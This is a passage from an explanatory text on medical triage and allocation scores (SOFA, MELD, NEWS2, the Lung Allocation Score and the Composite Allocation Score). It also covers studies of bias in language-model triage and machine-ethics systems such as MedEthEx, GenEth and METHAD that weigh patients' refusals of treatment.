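A patient with a score of 7 would have been in the first group in New York but the second in Pennsylvania. More seriously, Black patients died less often than White patients with the same score, so SOFA overstated their risk. To equalise the death rates, Miller and colleagues had to raise the cut-offs for Black patients by 2 points. By that standard, in a shortage with room only for the first group, the Pennsylvania plan would have ranked Black patients too low in 15.6 per cent of their stays. One likely cause of the overstated risk is the kidney component, which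 uses creatinine, a waste product in the blood. Black patients have higher average creatinine than White patients with equally good kidneys.

None of these patients had COVID-19, and no hospital was rationing when they were treated. Evidence from the pandemic supports the same conclusion but is weaker. *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* covers 498 intensive care patients whom staff scored in case rationing began. Black patients were nearly twice as likely as other patients to be placed in the lowest priority group. This doesn't prove bias, because one group may arrive sicker than another. Comparing scores with death rates is a better test. *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes* reports higher SOFA scores for Black patients with COVID-19 but no significant difference in deaths. That is consistent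 with SOFA overstating their risk, but it doesn't show that the death rates were equal. *The Impact of Black Race on Pneumonia Severity Scoring Systems* (2026) cites a study of 166,751 intensive care patients in which SOFA and two other scores overpredicted deaths among both Black and Hispanic patients.

The Model for End-stage Liver Disease (MELD) had a similar change of use. Researchers built it to predict death within three months of a procedure that relieves pressure in the liver's veins. In 2002 the US transplant system adopted it to rank people waiting for a liver, with the highest score first, as a measure of how soon they would die without one. The original formula is

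MELD = 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 6.43,

where ln is the natural logarithm, INR measures how slowly the blood clots, and the other two are blood levels in milligrams per decilitre. A patient with a bilirubin of 3, an INR of 1.8 and a creatinine of 1.5 scores 21. Later versions add further measurements.

| Tool | What the number rests on | Who comes first |
|---|---|---|
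| ESI, levels 1 and 2 | Expert opinion about danger | Lowest number |
| ESI, levels 3 to 5 | Predicted use of resources | Lowest number |
| Manchester | Expert opinion about safe waiting time | Shortest target |
| NEWS2 | Points tested against death or collapse within a day | Highest score |
| SOFA | Organ failure, tested against death in hospital | Lowest score, in ventilator plans |
| MELD | Predicted death within three months | Highest score |

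### When urgency and benefit give opposite orders

Treatment may do little to reduce a high risk of death. Suppose three patients need the same bed, and the figures below are their risks of dying today.

| Patient | Risk without treatment | Risk with treatment | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
| B | 20% | 5% | 15 points |
| C | 4% | 3% | 1 point |

A program puts A first if it ranks patients by risk, and B first if it ranks them by benefit. With 100 such pairs and one bed per pair, treating every A would leave 55 + 20 = 75 people dead, and treating every B would leave 60 + 5 = 65. Ranking patients by their chance of surviving with treatment puts C first, although C gains least. The ventilator plans used something close to this last rule, but only for patients who already met the usual criteria for intensive care, which should exclude most people like C.

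Urgency matters when staff can treat everyone eventually and must choose an order. Suppose a second bed will be free in four hours. By then treatment would do nothing for A, but it would help B as much as it would now. Treating A first leaves 55 + 5 = 60 deaths per 100 pairs, while treating B first leaves 60 + 5 = 65. So A should go first, even though B should get the bed if there is only one. The score that gives the right order is

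cost of waiting = benefit if treated now − benefit if treated later.

A would lose 5 − 0 = 5 points of benefit by waiting, and B would lose 15 − 15 = 0. If the delay would cut B's benefit to 8 points, B would lose 7 by waiting and should go first. None of the tools in the earlier table estimates this loss. A designer who needs it has to combine a risk score with evidence about how well the treatment works and how fast its effect declines with delay.

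### Language models that assign triage levels

Since nurses make many triage errors, software might do better. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* cites an accuracy of 75.7 per cent for KATE, a dedicated triage program, against 59.8 per cent for nurses. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (2026) reports that agreement between general language models and human raters in earlier studies ranged from a kappa of 0.125 to 0.899.

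*Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 39,375 real cases from a Greek university hospital. The models received each patient's age, symptoms and any recorded vital signs, and their ESI levels were compared with those physicians had assigned on arrival. Agreement, measured by a weighted kappa that penalises large errors more, ranged from 0.18 for GPT-5 in its instant mode to 0.47 for DeepSeek v3.1. The models tended to over-triage. However, the study measured agreement with physicians rather than accuracy against patient outcomes, so a model's score fell whenever it was right and the physician was wrong.

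A simpler task is to rank two patients by urgency without scoring either. Narang, Addo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage*, drew pairs of notes from 228,104 children's visits. GPT-5-mini picked the more urgent child 73 per cent of the time, and was more accurate when the children differed more in urgency.

Small sets of written cases can make a model look better or worse than it is. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (2026) reports 89 per cent accuracy for six models on 50 cases, but half the cases were emergencies, so a program that always answered "emergency" would have scored 50 per cent.

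The form of the answer also affects measured triage errors. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave six models 60 cases written for an earlier study. With that study's multiple-choice instructions, 81.8 per cent of answers fell within the accepted range. On the four clear emergencies, the models under-triaged 17 per cent of the time when they had to pick a letter and 50 per cent when they replied in prose. All of those prose errors were advice to get care the same day, which the graders placed in the category "within 24 to 48 hours". Sixty per cent of the prose answers on these cases also told the patient to check or report something that could make the case more urgent, as a nurse on the telephone would, but a single-letter answer can't include such advice.

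### Details that should not change the level

Two studies tested whether changing facts irrelevant to urgency would change the ESI level. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) used 9,346 pairs of cases built from a Boston hospital's records. The cases in each pair differed only in the patient's gender and first name. Five models matched the nurse's level in 35 to 44 per cent of cases, and swapping the gender and name changed the model's level in 9.9 to 43.8 per cent of pairs. When DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the two versions different levels, the woman got the less urgent one about twice as often as the man.

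Some of these changes had nothing to do with gender. Young and Matthews also ran the cases with name, age and gender removed, which should make the two versions identical. Nemotron-3-Super, the model with the 43.8 per cent rate, still gave them different urgency levels 63.5 per cent of the time, so its results are mostly evidence of instability. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its answer as often as before, about 12 per cent of the time, but the changes no longer disadvantaged women, so its bias seems to come from the personal details. For Gemini-3-Flash, removing these details cut the rate from 11.7 to 0.5 per cent with little loss of accuracy. Removing them is an easy precaution, although a designer may want to keep age, which can matter clinically.

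Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, took 352 children's cases and added one detail at a time, such as the family's insurance or how busy the department was. The models had instructions to ignore such details, but the small model Qwen2.5-7B still changed its urgency rating in 16.0 per cent of tests. After further training on triage cases, the rate fell to 5.3 per cent, and the model still rated every case as more urgent when a seizure was added.

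A few of the added details, such as arrival by ambulance, can be medically relevant, but an overnight or weekend rush has no bearing on how ill a child is. Mentioning one still led the retrained model to choose a less urgent level in 10.5 per cent of cases. A larger medical model, MedGemma-27B-IT, changed its level in 41 per cent of tests, so neither size nor medical training is a safeguard. The study tested only models that a hospital could run on its own computers, and the rates may not hold for the strongest commercial systems.

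### Treatment already given

Hospitals treat the patients they think are in danger, and the records used to train urgency models show outcomes after that treatment. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model trained on pneumonia records that had learned to count asthma as a sign of low risk. Patients with asthma had died less often because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care.

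Suppose that 40 of every 100 patients with one condition would die untreated, but staff treat them all immediately and only 10 die. Another condition kills 15 of every 100 patients, and staff treat it less urgently. A model trained on these deaths ranks the second condition as more urgent. If the hospital follows the model and makes the first group wait, deaths in that group could rise from 10 towards 40. Successful treatment also makes a good alarm look worse in testing, because a patient who survives because a NEWS2 alert brought a doctor in time counts as a false alarm.

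One remedy is to include the treatment in the score. If the man with the chest infection gets oxygen and his saturation rises to 97 per cent, he loses 1 point for saturation and gains 2 for being on oxygen, so his total rises from 6 to 7. Without the oxygen item it would fall to 5, although his lungs are no better. The original MELD rules make a similar adjustment for dialysis, which lowers creatinine. The formula uses a fixed creatinine value of 4.0 for anyone who has had dialysis twice in the past week. The patient who scored 21 would then score 30.

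A treatment item, such as being on oxygen, records a decision by staff as well as a fact about the patient. In the COVID-19 study of NEWS2, being on oxygen predicted death within two days better than any other item, including oxygen saturation. A model that relies heavily on this item can't give much warning before staff have noticed the problem. If staff are slower to give oxygen to some patients, those patients will also get lower scores.

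Missing care also distorts the data. Miller and colleagues followed the standard practice of scoring a missing test as normal, so a patient whose liver nobody tested gets 0 for the liver. Under Sax and colleagues' standard for correct triage, a man with chest pain counts as over-triaged if a nurse puts him on level 3 and the doctor wrongly dismisses him after one test. Their figures could therefore understate under-triage in any group that doctors tend to under-treat.

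A designer can reduce these problems by training the model only on readings taken before treatment began and having it estimate each patient's risk with and without prompt treatment. The risk without prompt treatment is hard to estimate because no hospital will randomly assign septic patients to wait. The outcomes of patients who waited longer only because the department was busy give some evidence, as long as busy periods don't also bring sicker patients or worse care.

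## Weighing harm and benefit against a patient's refusal

To decide what to do when a patient refuses treatment, a robot needs both an estimate of what she risks by going without it and a weight for her refusal, which someone has to choose. Researchers have built several systems for this decision, and the earliest, MedEthEx, is small enough to check by hand.

### MedEthEx and its four cases

MedEthEx advises a healthcare worker whose competent adult patient has refused a recommended treatment. The worker can accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. Anderson and colleagues grade each action on three prima facie duties: preventing harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. They take these duties from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*.

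The harm grade runs from −2, for an action likely to cause severe harm that the worker could have prevented, to +2, for one likely to prevent severe harm. The benefit grade covers improvements in quality of life in the same way. Autonomy has three grades. Trying again to change the patient's mind scores −1, accepting a decision that may not be fully autonomous scores +1, and accepting a fully autonomous one scores +2. For a decision to count as fully autonomous, the patient must understand the situation and the consequences of refusing, and the decision must be sufficiently free of outside constraints, such as lack of money, and inner ones, such as pain or irrational fear.

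Harm and benefit can each be absent, moderate or large, and the decision is either fully autonomous or not, so there are 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible cases. Anderson and colleagues trained the program on four of them. The grades below are in the order harm, benefit, autonomy.

| Case | Try again | Accept | Right answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | Accept | −4, −4, +3 |
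| 2. Refuses a drug that would only ease a virus's symptoms, because of false rumours about its safety | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | Accept | 0, −2, +2 |
| 3. Refuses chemotherapy that would add a few months, having convinced himself that he has no cancer | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | Try again | +2, +2, −2 |
| 4. Refuses simple surgery on a large facial growth, resigned to being an outcast | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | Try again | 0, +4, −2 |

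The last column subtracts the wrong action's grades from the right action's, so a positive number means that the duty favours the right action.

The program then looks for a rule that accepts these four differences and rejects their opposites, which come from swapping the two actions. It uses *inductive logic programming*, a technique that produces rules people can read instead of a set of weights. The rule it found has four clauses, each setting a minimum for each difference:

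| Clause | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any | Any | +3 |
| 2 | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| 3 | +1 | Any | −2 |
| 4 | Any | +3 | −2 |

One action is preferable to another if the differences between them meet every minimum in at least one clause. In case 3, trying again differs from accepting by +2, +2, −2. Clauses 1 and 2 fail because −2 on autonomy is too low, and clause 4 fails because +2 on benefit is too low. Clause 3 holds, so trying again is preferable. Accepting differs from trying again by −2, −2, +2, which fails all four clauses, so trying again is the program's only possible output.

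In words, the worker should accept any fully autonomous refusal. If the refusal is less than fully autonomous, the worker should try again when accepting it would allow any preventable harm or a large loss of benefit. If the woman in the earlier example understands what insulin does and is thinking clearly when she refuses it, MedEthEx recommends accepting her decision, even though she may die. If she refuses because she wrongly thinks she has already taken it, MedEthEx recommends trying again.

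The four clauses give exactly one answer in each of the 18 cases, but they can conflict elsewhere. Suppose one action is better than another by 1 on harm and 1 on autonomy, and worse by 4 on benefit. Clause 3 favours the first action and clause 2 favours the second. This can't happen in MedEthEx's dilemma, but it could when a robot has more than two options.

### Two objections to the training cases

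In case 3, Anderson and colleagues score one fact under two duties. They count dying sooner as a harm and the loss of a somewhat longer life as a missed benefit, but these are the same few months. If the months count only as a harm, the difference is +2, 0, −2, and clause 3 still recommends trying again. If they count only as a benefit, the difference is 0, +2, −2, which is case 2 with the actions swapped, so the rule recommends accepting the refusal. The program's advice to a dying man therefore depends on how the ethicist classified the lost months.

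The other objection is to the source of the right answers, which Anderson and colleagues took from the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from their own project's ethicist. Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, object that experiments have found moral intuitions sensitive to irrelevant features of a situation, and that professional ethicists' intuitions are probably no more reliable than other people's. Their evidence for the second claim is indirect, since it concerns whether ethicists behave as they say people should. Hooker and Kim also point out that the method does not help where ethicists disagree.

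A mistake by the ethicist matters more when there are so few training cases. The program generated each clause from a single case, and clause 3 decides six of the 18 possible cases. If the ethicist was wrong about the man with cancer, the program may also be wrong about five other kinds of patient. But a reader can trace the clause back to that man and dispute the judgment about him, which is much harder with a model trained on thousands of opinions.

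### Why no weights fit, and how new labels help

A weighted sum of the three differences would be simpler than four clauses, and the right action would win if the total was positive. Anderson and colleagues say that fixed weights can't express how the duties relate, and for these grades they are correct. The proof takes three steps:

1. Suppose some set of weights gives all four cases a positive total.
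2. Add together 2 × case 1, 2 × case 2, 4 × case 3 and 1 × case 4. The result must also be positive, since it adds up positive numbers.
3. But the differences cancel. Harm gives −8 + 0 + 8 + 0 = 0, benefit gives −8 − 4 + 8 + 4 = 0, and autonomy gives 6 + 4 − 8 − 2 = 0. The total is 0 whatever the weights are, so no such weights exist.

Cases 1 and 3 cause most of the difficulty. In case 1, an autonomy difference of 3 must outweigh differences of 4 on harm and 4 on benefit, while in case 3, differences of 2 on harm and 2 on benefit must outweigh an autonomy difference of 2.

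The proof takes the labels as fixed, though, and they show only an order. Nothing in the definitions says that a fully autonomous refusal deserves just one point more than a doubtful one. Suppose the designer relabels respect for a fully autonomous choice from +2 to +10 and leaves every other grade alone. The autonomy difference in case 1 becomes 10 − (−1) = 11. Weights of 1 for harm, 1 for benefit and 1.5 for autonomy now fit all four cases:

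| Case | Total with the old label | Total with the new label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 − 4 + 4.5 = −3.5 | −4 − 4 + 16.5 = +8.5 |
| 2 | 0 − 2 + 3 = +1 | +1 |
| 3 | 2 + 2 − 3 = +1 | +1 |
| 4 | 0 + 4 − 3 = +1 | +1 |

Any label above +3 would work with suitable weights. The conclusion that weights can't work therefore fails the relabelling test, because it holds for one permitted set of labels but not for another. The failure was at least partly due to the labels. Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, repeat that they had formally proved linear weights inadequate, but the proof covers only the grades they chose.

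The new total can also reproduce the whole rule. With weights of 1, 1 and 1.5, it gives a different answer from the four clauses in one of the 18 cases, where the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would allow some harm but no loss of benefit. Raising the weight on harm to 2 removes the difference and also fits the Andersons' view that harm should count for more than a missed benefit.

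There is still a good argument for the clauses. With the corrected weights, harm and benefit together can contribute at most 4 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 12, while a fully autonomous refusal contributes 16.5. Like the large weight on survival in the earlier example, the large label implicitly gives such a refusal strict priority, and that priority could fail if somebody added another duty. Clause 1 makes the priority explicit. Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025), in *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, cite the philosopher Shelly Kagan, who argued that the moral status of an act is usually not a sum of separate contributions from each factor. MedEthEx's cases seem to illustrate this, since the reason for a refusal changes whether the lost benefit matters.

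Hooker and Kim object to putting any number on autonomy. They imagine a company that gives false testimony to send an innocent manager to prison because this will raise its share price. If 10,000 shareholders each gain 1 point, forbidding the violation requires a score of −10,001, although −2 would be enough with one shareholder. This objection is strong against a weighted sum but weaker against MedEthEx's rule, because clause 1 sets no limit on how much benefit a fully autonomous choice can override.

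### A robot whose scores change by the hour

The Andersons' medication robot has to decide whether and when to act. It calculates its grades on the three duties from the physician's four figures for harm, benefit and timing, and updates them as time passes. According to Anderson and Anderson, it reminds the patient once its rule favours doing so. It emails the overseer only when the patient could be harmed or lose considerable benefit.

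The timeline below uses invented figures. Three people refuse different medicines at 8:00. Each score rises at a steady rate to its maximum: lost benefit of 1 after four hours for the painkiller, harm of 1 after twelve hours for the blood-pressure tablet, and harm of 2 after four hours for insulin. The robot reminds them when their score reaches 0.5. It sends a notification when harm reaches 1 or lost benefit reaches 2, because its rule covers any harm but only a severe loss of benefit.

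| Time | Painkiller (lost benefit) | Blood-pressure tablet (harm) | Insulin (harm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9:00 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.5, remind |
| 10:00 | 0.5, remind | 0.17 | 1.0, notify |
| 14:00 | 1.0 | 0.5, remind | 2.0 |
| 20:00 | 1.0 | 1.0, notify | 2.0 |

The robot never reports the refused painkiller, however long the refusal lasts. The table leaves out the benefit of the other two medicines to avoid double counting.

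Using straight lines strongly affects when the system notifies the overseer. If the harm from missing insulin grew with the square of the time, it would reach 0.5 at 10:00 and 1 at about 10:50, and the notification would come nearly an hour later. A maximum and a deadline don't determine the curve between them, so a physician who knows that a drug is safe to miss for two hours and dangerous after three can't express this with these four figures.

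The robot's rule also differs from MedEthEx's in that the robot must challenge any refusal if accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely neglect the patient's welfare. MedEthEx recommended this only for refusals that were not fully autonomous. The robot assumes that its patient is a competent adult and never asks why she refused. It would therefore remind the religious patient from case 1, and then report the refusal to the overseer.

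One could reply that a reminder intrudes much less than treatment does, and that the physician who gets the email can find out whether the refusal was autonomous. This reply is reasonable for a single refusal, but less convincing when a patient refuses every morning for the same considered reason and the robot reports it each time.

The Nao robot was a first step towards EthEl, a planned eldercare robot that would use such rules to choose among all its tasks. For example, EthEl would interrupt its rounds to fetch a nurse for a distressed resident, and return to its charger when nothing else was pressing. *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, by Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, describes a later version that scores six actions on seven duties, including keeping its commitments and staying charged. In a worked example, reminding the patient scores 0 on autonomy, warning her scores −1 and notifying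 someone scores −2. These scores measure how far the robot intrudes, not whether the patient understands what she is refusing.

Hooker and Kim offer a richer account, in which an action violates autonomy when it interferes with somebody's plan, including the conditions built into the plan. If a man means to cross the road once no cars are coming, pulling him out of the way of a car he hasn't seen doesn't violate his autonomy, because his plan didn't include crossing in front of it. Similarly, if a woman skips her insulin because she thinks she has already taken it, her plan is still to take one dose, and a reminder helps her carry it out. A woman who has decided to stop taking insulin has a different plan, and repeated attempts to get her to take it may well interfere with that plan. Grades based on intrusion alone would treat both women the same way. A robot using this account would have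 to learn each person's reasons, probably by asking.

### When two cases contradict each other

GenEth is the Andersons' general tool for building such rules with an ethicist. The ethicist enters cases one at a time, and the program adds duties to its list or widens its range of grades when the cases require it.

Anderson and Anderson's examples concern a car that can take control from its driver. One driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital, and the ethicist says the car should leave her in control. Another is going far over the limit for no apparent reason, and the ethicist says the car should take over. If the only duties are respecting the driver's autonomy and keeping to the speed limit, each graded from −1 to +1, the two cases have the same profile but opposite answers. GenEth treats this as a contradiction, and the ethicist must either name a morally relevant feature that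 only one case has or say that the cases differ in degree. The published profiles do both, adding a duty to prevent imminent harm to people, which favours leaving the first driver in control, and grading the second driver's speeding −2 instead of −1.

This is similar to the effect of the +10 label in MedEthEx. A designer who finds that no weights fit can check whether two grades are too close together before giving up on weights. But an ethicist can always remove a contradiction by adding another duty, so a rule that fits every case may only describe those cases. GenEth produced a rule with five clauses from six driving cases.

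One of those clauses favours taking control whenever doing so keeps the car better in its lane, however badly that satisfies its other duties. If a driver swerves out of her lane to avoid a child, this clause favours steering her back, while another favours leaving her in control because that prevents harm. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that the rule is incomplete and expect further cases to refine it. They also compared GenEth's rules with five ethicists' answers in what they call an Ethical Turing Test.

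### METHAD

*Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (Meier, Hein and colleagues, 2022) describes METHAD, a Medical Ethics Advisor that scores a treatment from 0 (strongly against) to 1 (strongly in favour). The program was designed for several kinds of dilemma, including refusals, advance directives, consent in children, futile treatment and other problems that hospitals refer to ethics committees.

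METHAD uses a *fuzzy cognitive map*, a network of 21 nodes joined by 54 weighted connections. Some nodes hold facts about the case, such as the patient's age or the likely gain in life expectancy. Others stand for the principles of beneficence, non-maleficence and autonomy. To update a node, the program multiplies the value of each node that feeds into it by the weight of the connection, adds up the results, and uses an S-shaped curve to turn the sum into a number between 0 and 1. It repeats this until the values settle.

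In a simplified example with invented weights, the output node receives +3 from a large medical benefit and −2 from a competent refusal. The sum is 1, and a standard S-curve, 1/(1 + e^−sum), turns it into 0.73, which favours treatment. If the refusal contributes −4 instead, the sum is −1 and the output is 0.27, which opposes treatment. As in the weighted sum above, the output opposes treatment only if the refusal outweighs the benefit.

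Meier and colleagues trained METHAD on 69 cases from published casebooks. Where a casebook gave no answer, their own ethics team judged what a committee would decide. They set the program's weights with a genetic algorithm, which tries random sets of weights, keeps the best ones, combines and alters them, and repeats. For fully competent patients who refused highly beneficial treatment, METHAD's output was at first 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the ethicists' answer. Meier (2026) explains in *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas* that in most of the training cases the patient wanted the medically best treatment, so the program had little evidence about whether the patient's wishes or the medical benefit should take priority when they conflicted.

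Meier and colleagues added variations of cases in which autonomy was the deciding factor. The finished program agreed with the ethicists in 92 per cent of refusals it had not seen, compared with 75 per cent of unseen cases overall. The collection contained only 11 refusals, so the 92 per cent figure is uncertain. Agreement was 27 per cent for the three mental health cases, where a patient's capacity to decide is often the main question.

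METHAD uses more information about autonomy than the Andersons' robot. Its user rates the patient's capacity to decide on four levels. If capacity is impaired, the program factors in how well an advance directive fits the present decision and how well a relative or other surrogate knows the patient's wishes. The user can also enter whether the patient cares more about a longer life or a better one, and how much risk the patient will accept.

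Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, objects that the program can report that "autonomy" was decisive without specifying what the word means in that case. Hildt also finds it arbitrary to count any output of 0.5 or more as support for treatment. Meier and colleagues' own example supports the second objection. An output of 0.45 counts as wrong if the ethicists said 0.6, while an output of 0.55 counts as right if they said 1.0, although the second error is three times as large. Reporting the number itself would help, because a clinician who sees 0.55 knows that the case is close.

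A general chatbot can explain its reasons in words, but those reasons may be wrong too. Meier reports that when GPT-4 was asked in 2023 about a woman who refused a caesarean section, it treated overriding her for her own sake as morally equivalent to overriding her to save the baby. That ignores a competent patient's right to refuse treatment when only she would be harmed. Current models may do better, but this kind of case caused problems for two very different programs.

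### Rules with stated exceptions

Townsend and colleagues use rules instead of weights. Each rule has the form "when A, then B, unless C", where C is an exception, or *defeater*, that cancels the default. They propose that doctors, carers, patients and other stakeholders should decide the rules, the exceptions and their order of priority. To encourage fairness, they would ask these stakeholders to choose as if they didn't know whether they would be the carer or the patient. The researchers wrote the four rules below as an illustration and plan to consult stakeholders next.

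| Refused medicine | Default | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Critical, such as insulin | Give it and call support at once | If urgency is moderate or low, hold off for two hours first |
| Not critical, such as a vitamin | Don't give it, and count the refusal | After ten refusals, call support and restart the count |

A nurse could read these rules in a minute and say what is wrong with them, which is their main advantage over METHAD's 54 connections. The most serious problem is that no rule depends on whether the refusal is autonomous. If a competent woman refuses insulin, the robot would give it to her anyway under these rules. MedEthEx would accept her decision, and the Andersons' robot would only remind her and send an email. The stakeholders could add an exception for fully autonomous refusals, but the robot would then have to recognise one or call a person who could.

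A readable rule can also change meaning when programmers translate it into code. The written rule gives a critical medicine of medium urgency the two-hour delay. The published code makes this exception only when urgency is *below* medium, so the robot would give the same medicine within one minute. The code also specifies "within" two hours, which allows the robot to act immediately, although the written rule requires it to wait. A designer can catch such errors by comparing the two versions on every combination of inputs, which is easy here because there are only two levels of importance, three levels of urgency and a count of refusals.

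### What the public would let a robot do

Some researchers have started to collect the kind of judgements that Townsend and colleagues want. In an online survey, 223 people in the United States read about Annie, who refuses a prescribed medicine and will have an episode of illness without it. The illness was one of eight non-fatal conditions, from mild vision impairment to acute schizophrenia. For each condition, respondents marked which of twelve robot actions they would permit. Six actions affected Annie's privacy, such as texting her doctor, and six affected her freedom, such as shutting off the television until she took the medicine.

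Respondents agreed that, whatever the condition, the robot could repeat its request but not restrain Annie. For the three most severe conditions, they would let it record the refusal and tell her doctor or someone she trusts. For the four mildest, they rejected most restrictions on her freedom. For about half of all combinations of action and condition, more than three quarters of respondents gave the same answer. They disagreed most about minor breaches of privacy for mild conditions and about restricting her freedom for severe ones, which are probably the cases where a designer most needs guidance.

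The survey has two weaknesses as a source of rules. Few respondents worked in health care and their median age was 34, so it provides little evidence of what older patients want. It also gave no reason for Annie's refusal. The three most severe conditions included depression and schizophrenia, and some respondents may have allowed more interference because they doubted that she could decide for herself, not because the illness was worse.

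Respondents didn't think that repeating a request violates a patient's autonomy, which conflicts with MedEthEx's score of −1 for trying again. A doctor who tries to change a patient's mind does more than a robot that asks twice, so both views may be correct. But if a designer moved MedEthEx's clauses into a robot and changed that score to 0, the autonomy difference in case 1 would fall from 3 to 2. Clause 1 requires a difference of 3, so it would no longer apply. Under clause 3, the robot would then keep asking the religious patient to take the antibiotic.

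## Ranking patients for a scarce treatment

Giving a refusal the wrong weight harms the patient who refused, but when patients compete for a donated organ, extra points for one patient move another down the list. Transplant services have ranked people by score for more than twenty years, so they offer some of the best evidence of what happens when an aggregate score is used to choose between people. The original MELD formula, described earlier, ranks liver patients by urgency alone, while the scores below also count how much a transplant would help.

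### The Lung Allocation Score

From 2005 to 2023 the United States ranked lung candidates aged 12 and over by the Lung Allocation Score. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) runs the national waiting list, and OPTN's *A Guide to Calculating the Lung Allocation Score* sets out the method. One statistical model predicts the candidate's chance of being alive on each day of the next year without a transplant, and another does the same for the year after a transplant. Both use facts such as age, diagnosis and how far the candidate can walk in six minutes. Adding up the 365 daily chances gives the expected number of days alive. If W is that number without a transplant and T is the number with one, then

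raw score = T − 2W.

The raw score runs from −730, for someone certain to live the year without a transplant and certain to die at once with one, to 365 for the reverse. The last step rescales it to run from 0 to 100:

Lung Allocation Score = 100 × (raw score + 730) / 1,095.

The 2 in the raw score affects patients' places on the list, though the rescaling does not. The benefit of a transplant over the year is T − W days, so the raw score equals (T − W) − W, which subtracts waiting-list survival a second time. Urgency therefore counts twice by design. The table shows scores for two invented patients.

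| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected days without a transplant (W) | 60 | 130 |
| Expected days with a transplant (T) | 260 | 350 |
| Benefit (T − W) | 200 | 220 |
| Raw score (T − 2W) | 140 | 90 |
| Lung Allocation Score | 79.5 | 74.9 |

B would gain 20 more days than A, but A goes first because A is likely to die sooner. That order is reasonable if B can probably wait for the next pair of lungs, but harder to justify otherwise.

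The score also counts only survival within one year. The guide gives the example of a 51-year-old with emphysema who can expect to live 361.7 days of the next year without a transplant and 346.6 with one. A transplant would shorten his expected survival in that year by about 15 days, yet he scores 32.3 and keeps a place on the list. Transplants are most dangerous early on, so for a fairly stable patient nearly all the benefit comes after the first year and isn't counted.

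### The Composite Allocation Score

The old score ranked people only within geographic zones. Valapour, Lehr and colleagues (2022) point out in *Expected effect of the lung Composite Allocation Score system* that a candidate 248 nautical miles from the donor came ahead of a sicker one at 252 because the first zone ended at 250.

In March 2023 OPTN replaced both the score and the zones with the Composite Allocation Score, a weighted sum of eight ratings that each run from 0 to 1. Each rating's weight is the most points a candidate can get for it. The federal Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), which oversees OPTN, publishes the formulas.

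| Item | Weight in 2023 | Weight since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency (expected survival over one year without a transplant) | 25 | 23.61 |
| Expected survival over five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Blood type that is hard to match | 5 | 4.72 |
| Antibodies that rule out many donors | 5 | 4.72 |
| Height that is hard to match | 5 | 4.72 |
| Joined the list before age 18 | 20 | 18.89 |
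| Has donated an organ | 5 | 4.72 |
| Closeness to the donor's hospital | 10 | 15 |

Urgency and later survival have equal weights, but this doesn't give them equal influence, because the influence of a rating also depends on how much it varies between candidates. The survival rating is a straight line, expected days divided by 1,826. According to Valapour, Masotti and colleagues, in *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*, about half the candidates on the list at the end of 2024 fell between 1,360 and 1,485 days. At a weight of 25, that whole range is worth 1.7 points. The urgency rating is a curve that rises steeply for the sickest:

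urgency rating = (25^(1 − W/365) − 1) / 24.

At a weight of 25, a candidate who can expect 335 days gets 0.3 points, one who can expect 210 days gets 3.0, and Patient A, who can expect 60 days, gets 14.3. Urgency still largely determines the ranking among very sick candidates.

### How OPTN chose the weights

OPTN inferred some of the weights from people's choices, a method covered in a later section. For urgency, later survival and closeness, its lung committee also wanted to know the effects of each set of weights, so Valapour and colleagues simulated the 2018 and 2019 waiting list under the old rules and under six versions of the new score. In the simulation of the old rules, 435 patients died on the list over the two years.

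| Weight on closeness | Deaths with equal weights on urgency and later survival | Deaths with urgency weighted double |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 260 | 231 |
| 15 | 269 | 236 |
| 20 | 280 | 247 |

The committee chose equal weights and 10 for closeness, although doubling the weight on urgency prevented 29 more deaths in the simulation. It preferred equal weights because they sent more lungs to the candidates with the longest predicted survival. The simulation could follow recipients for only two years, and the share who died in that time was about the same in both versions (23.4 and 23.7 per cent). The committee therefore accepted more deaths on the waiting list in return for a long-term gain that the simulation could not show, though that may still be the right choice.

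The simulations behind the policy also contained a serious error. People with blood type O can only receive lungs from type O donors, but the program let them receive lungs from anyone. It therefore predicted that they would get more transplants under the new score, and OPTN gave them only 0.455 points for blood type. In the first three months, their transplants fell from 308 to 276. In September 2023 OPTN raised the figure to 5 points. Lyden, Valapour and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type*, found that the type O transplant rate then rose by 29 per cent. They also estimated that using the corrected points from the start would have left the total number of deaths at about 105, with 4.6 fewer among type O candidates and 4.1 more among type A. The correction probably saved few lives overall, and it mainly shared the risk of dying more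 evenly.

### Where the missing points went

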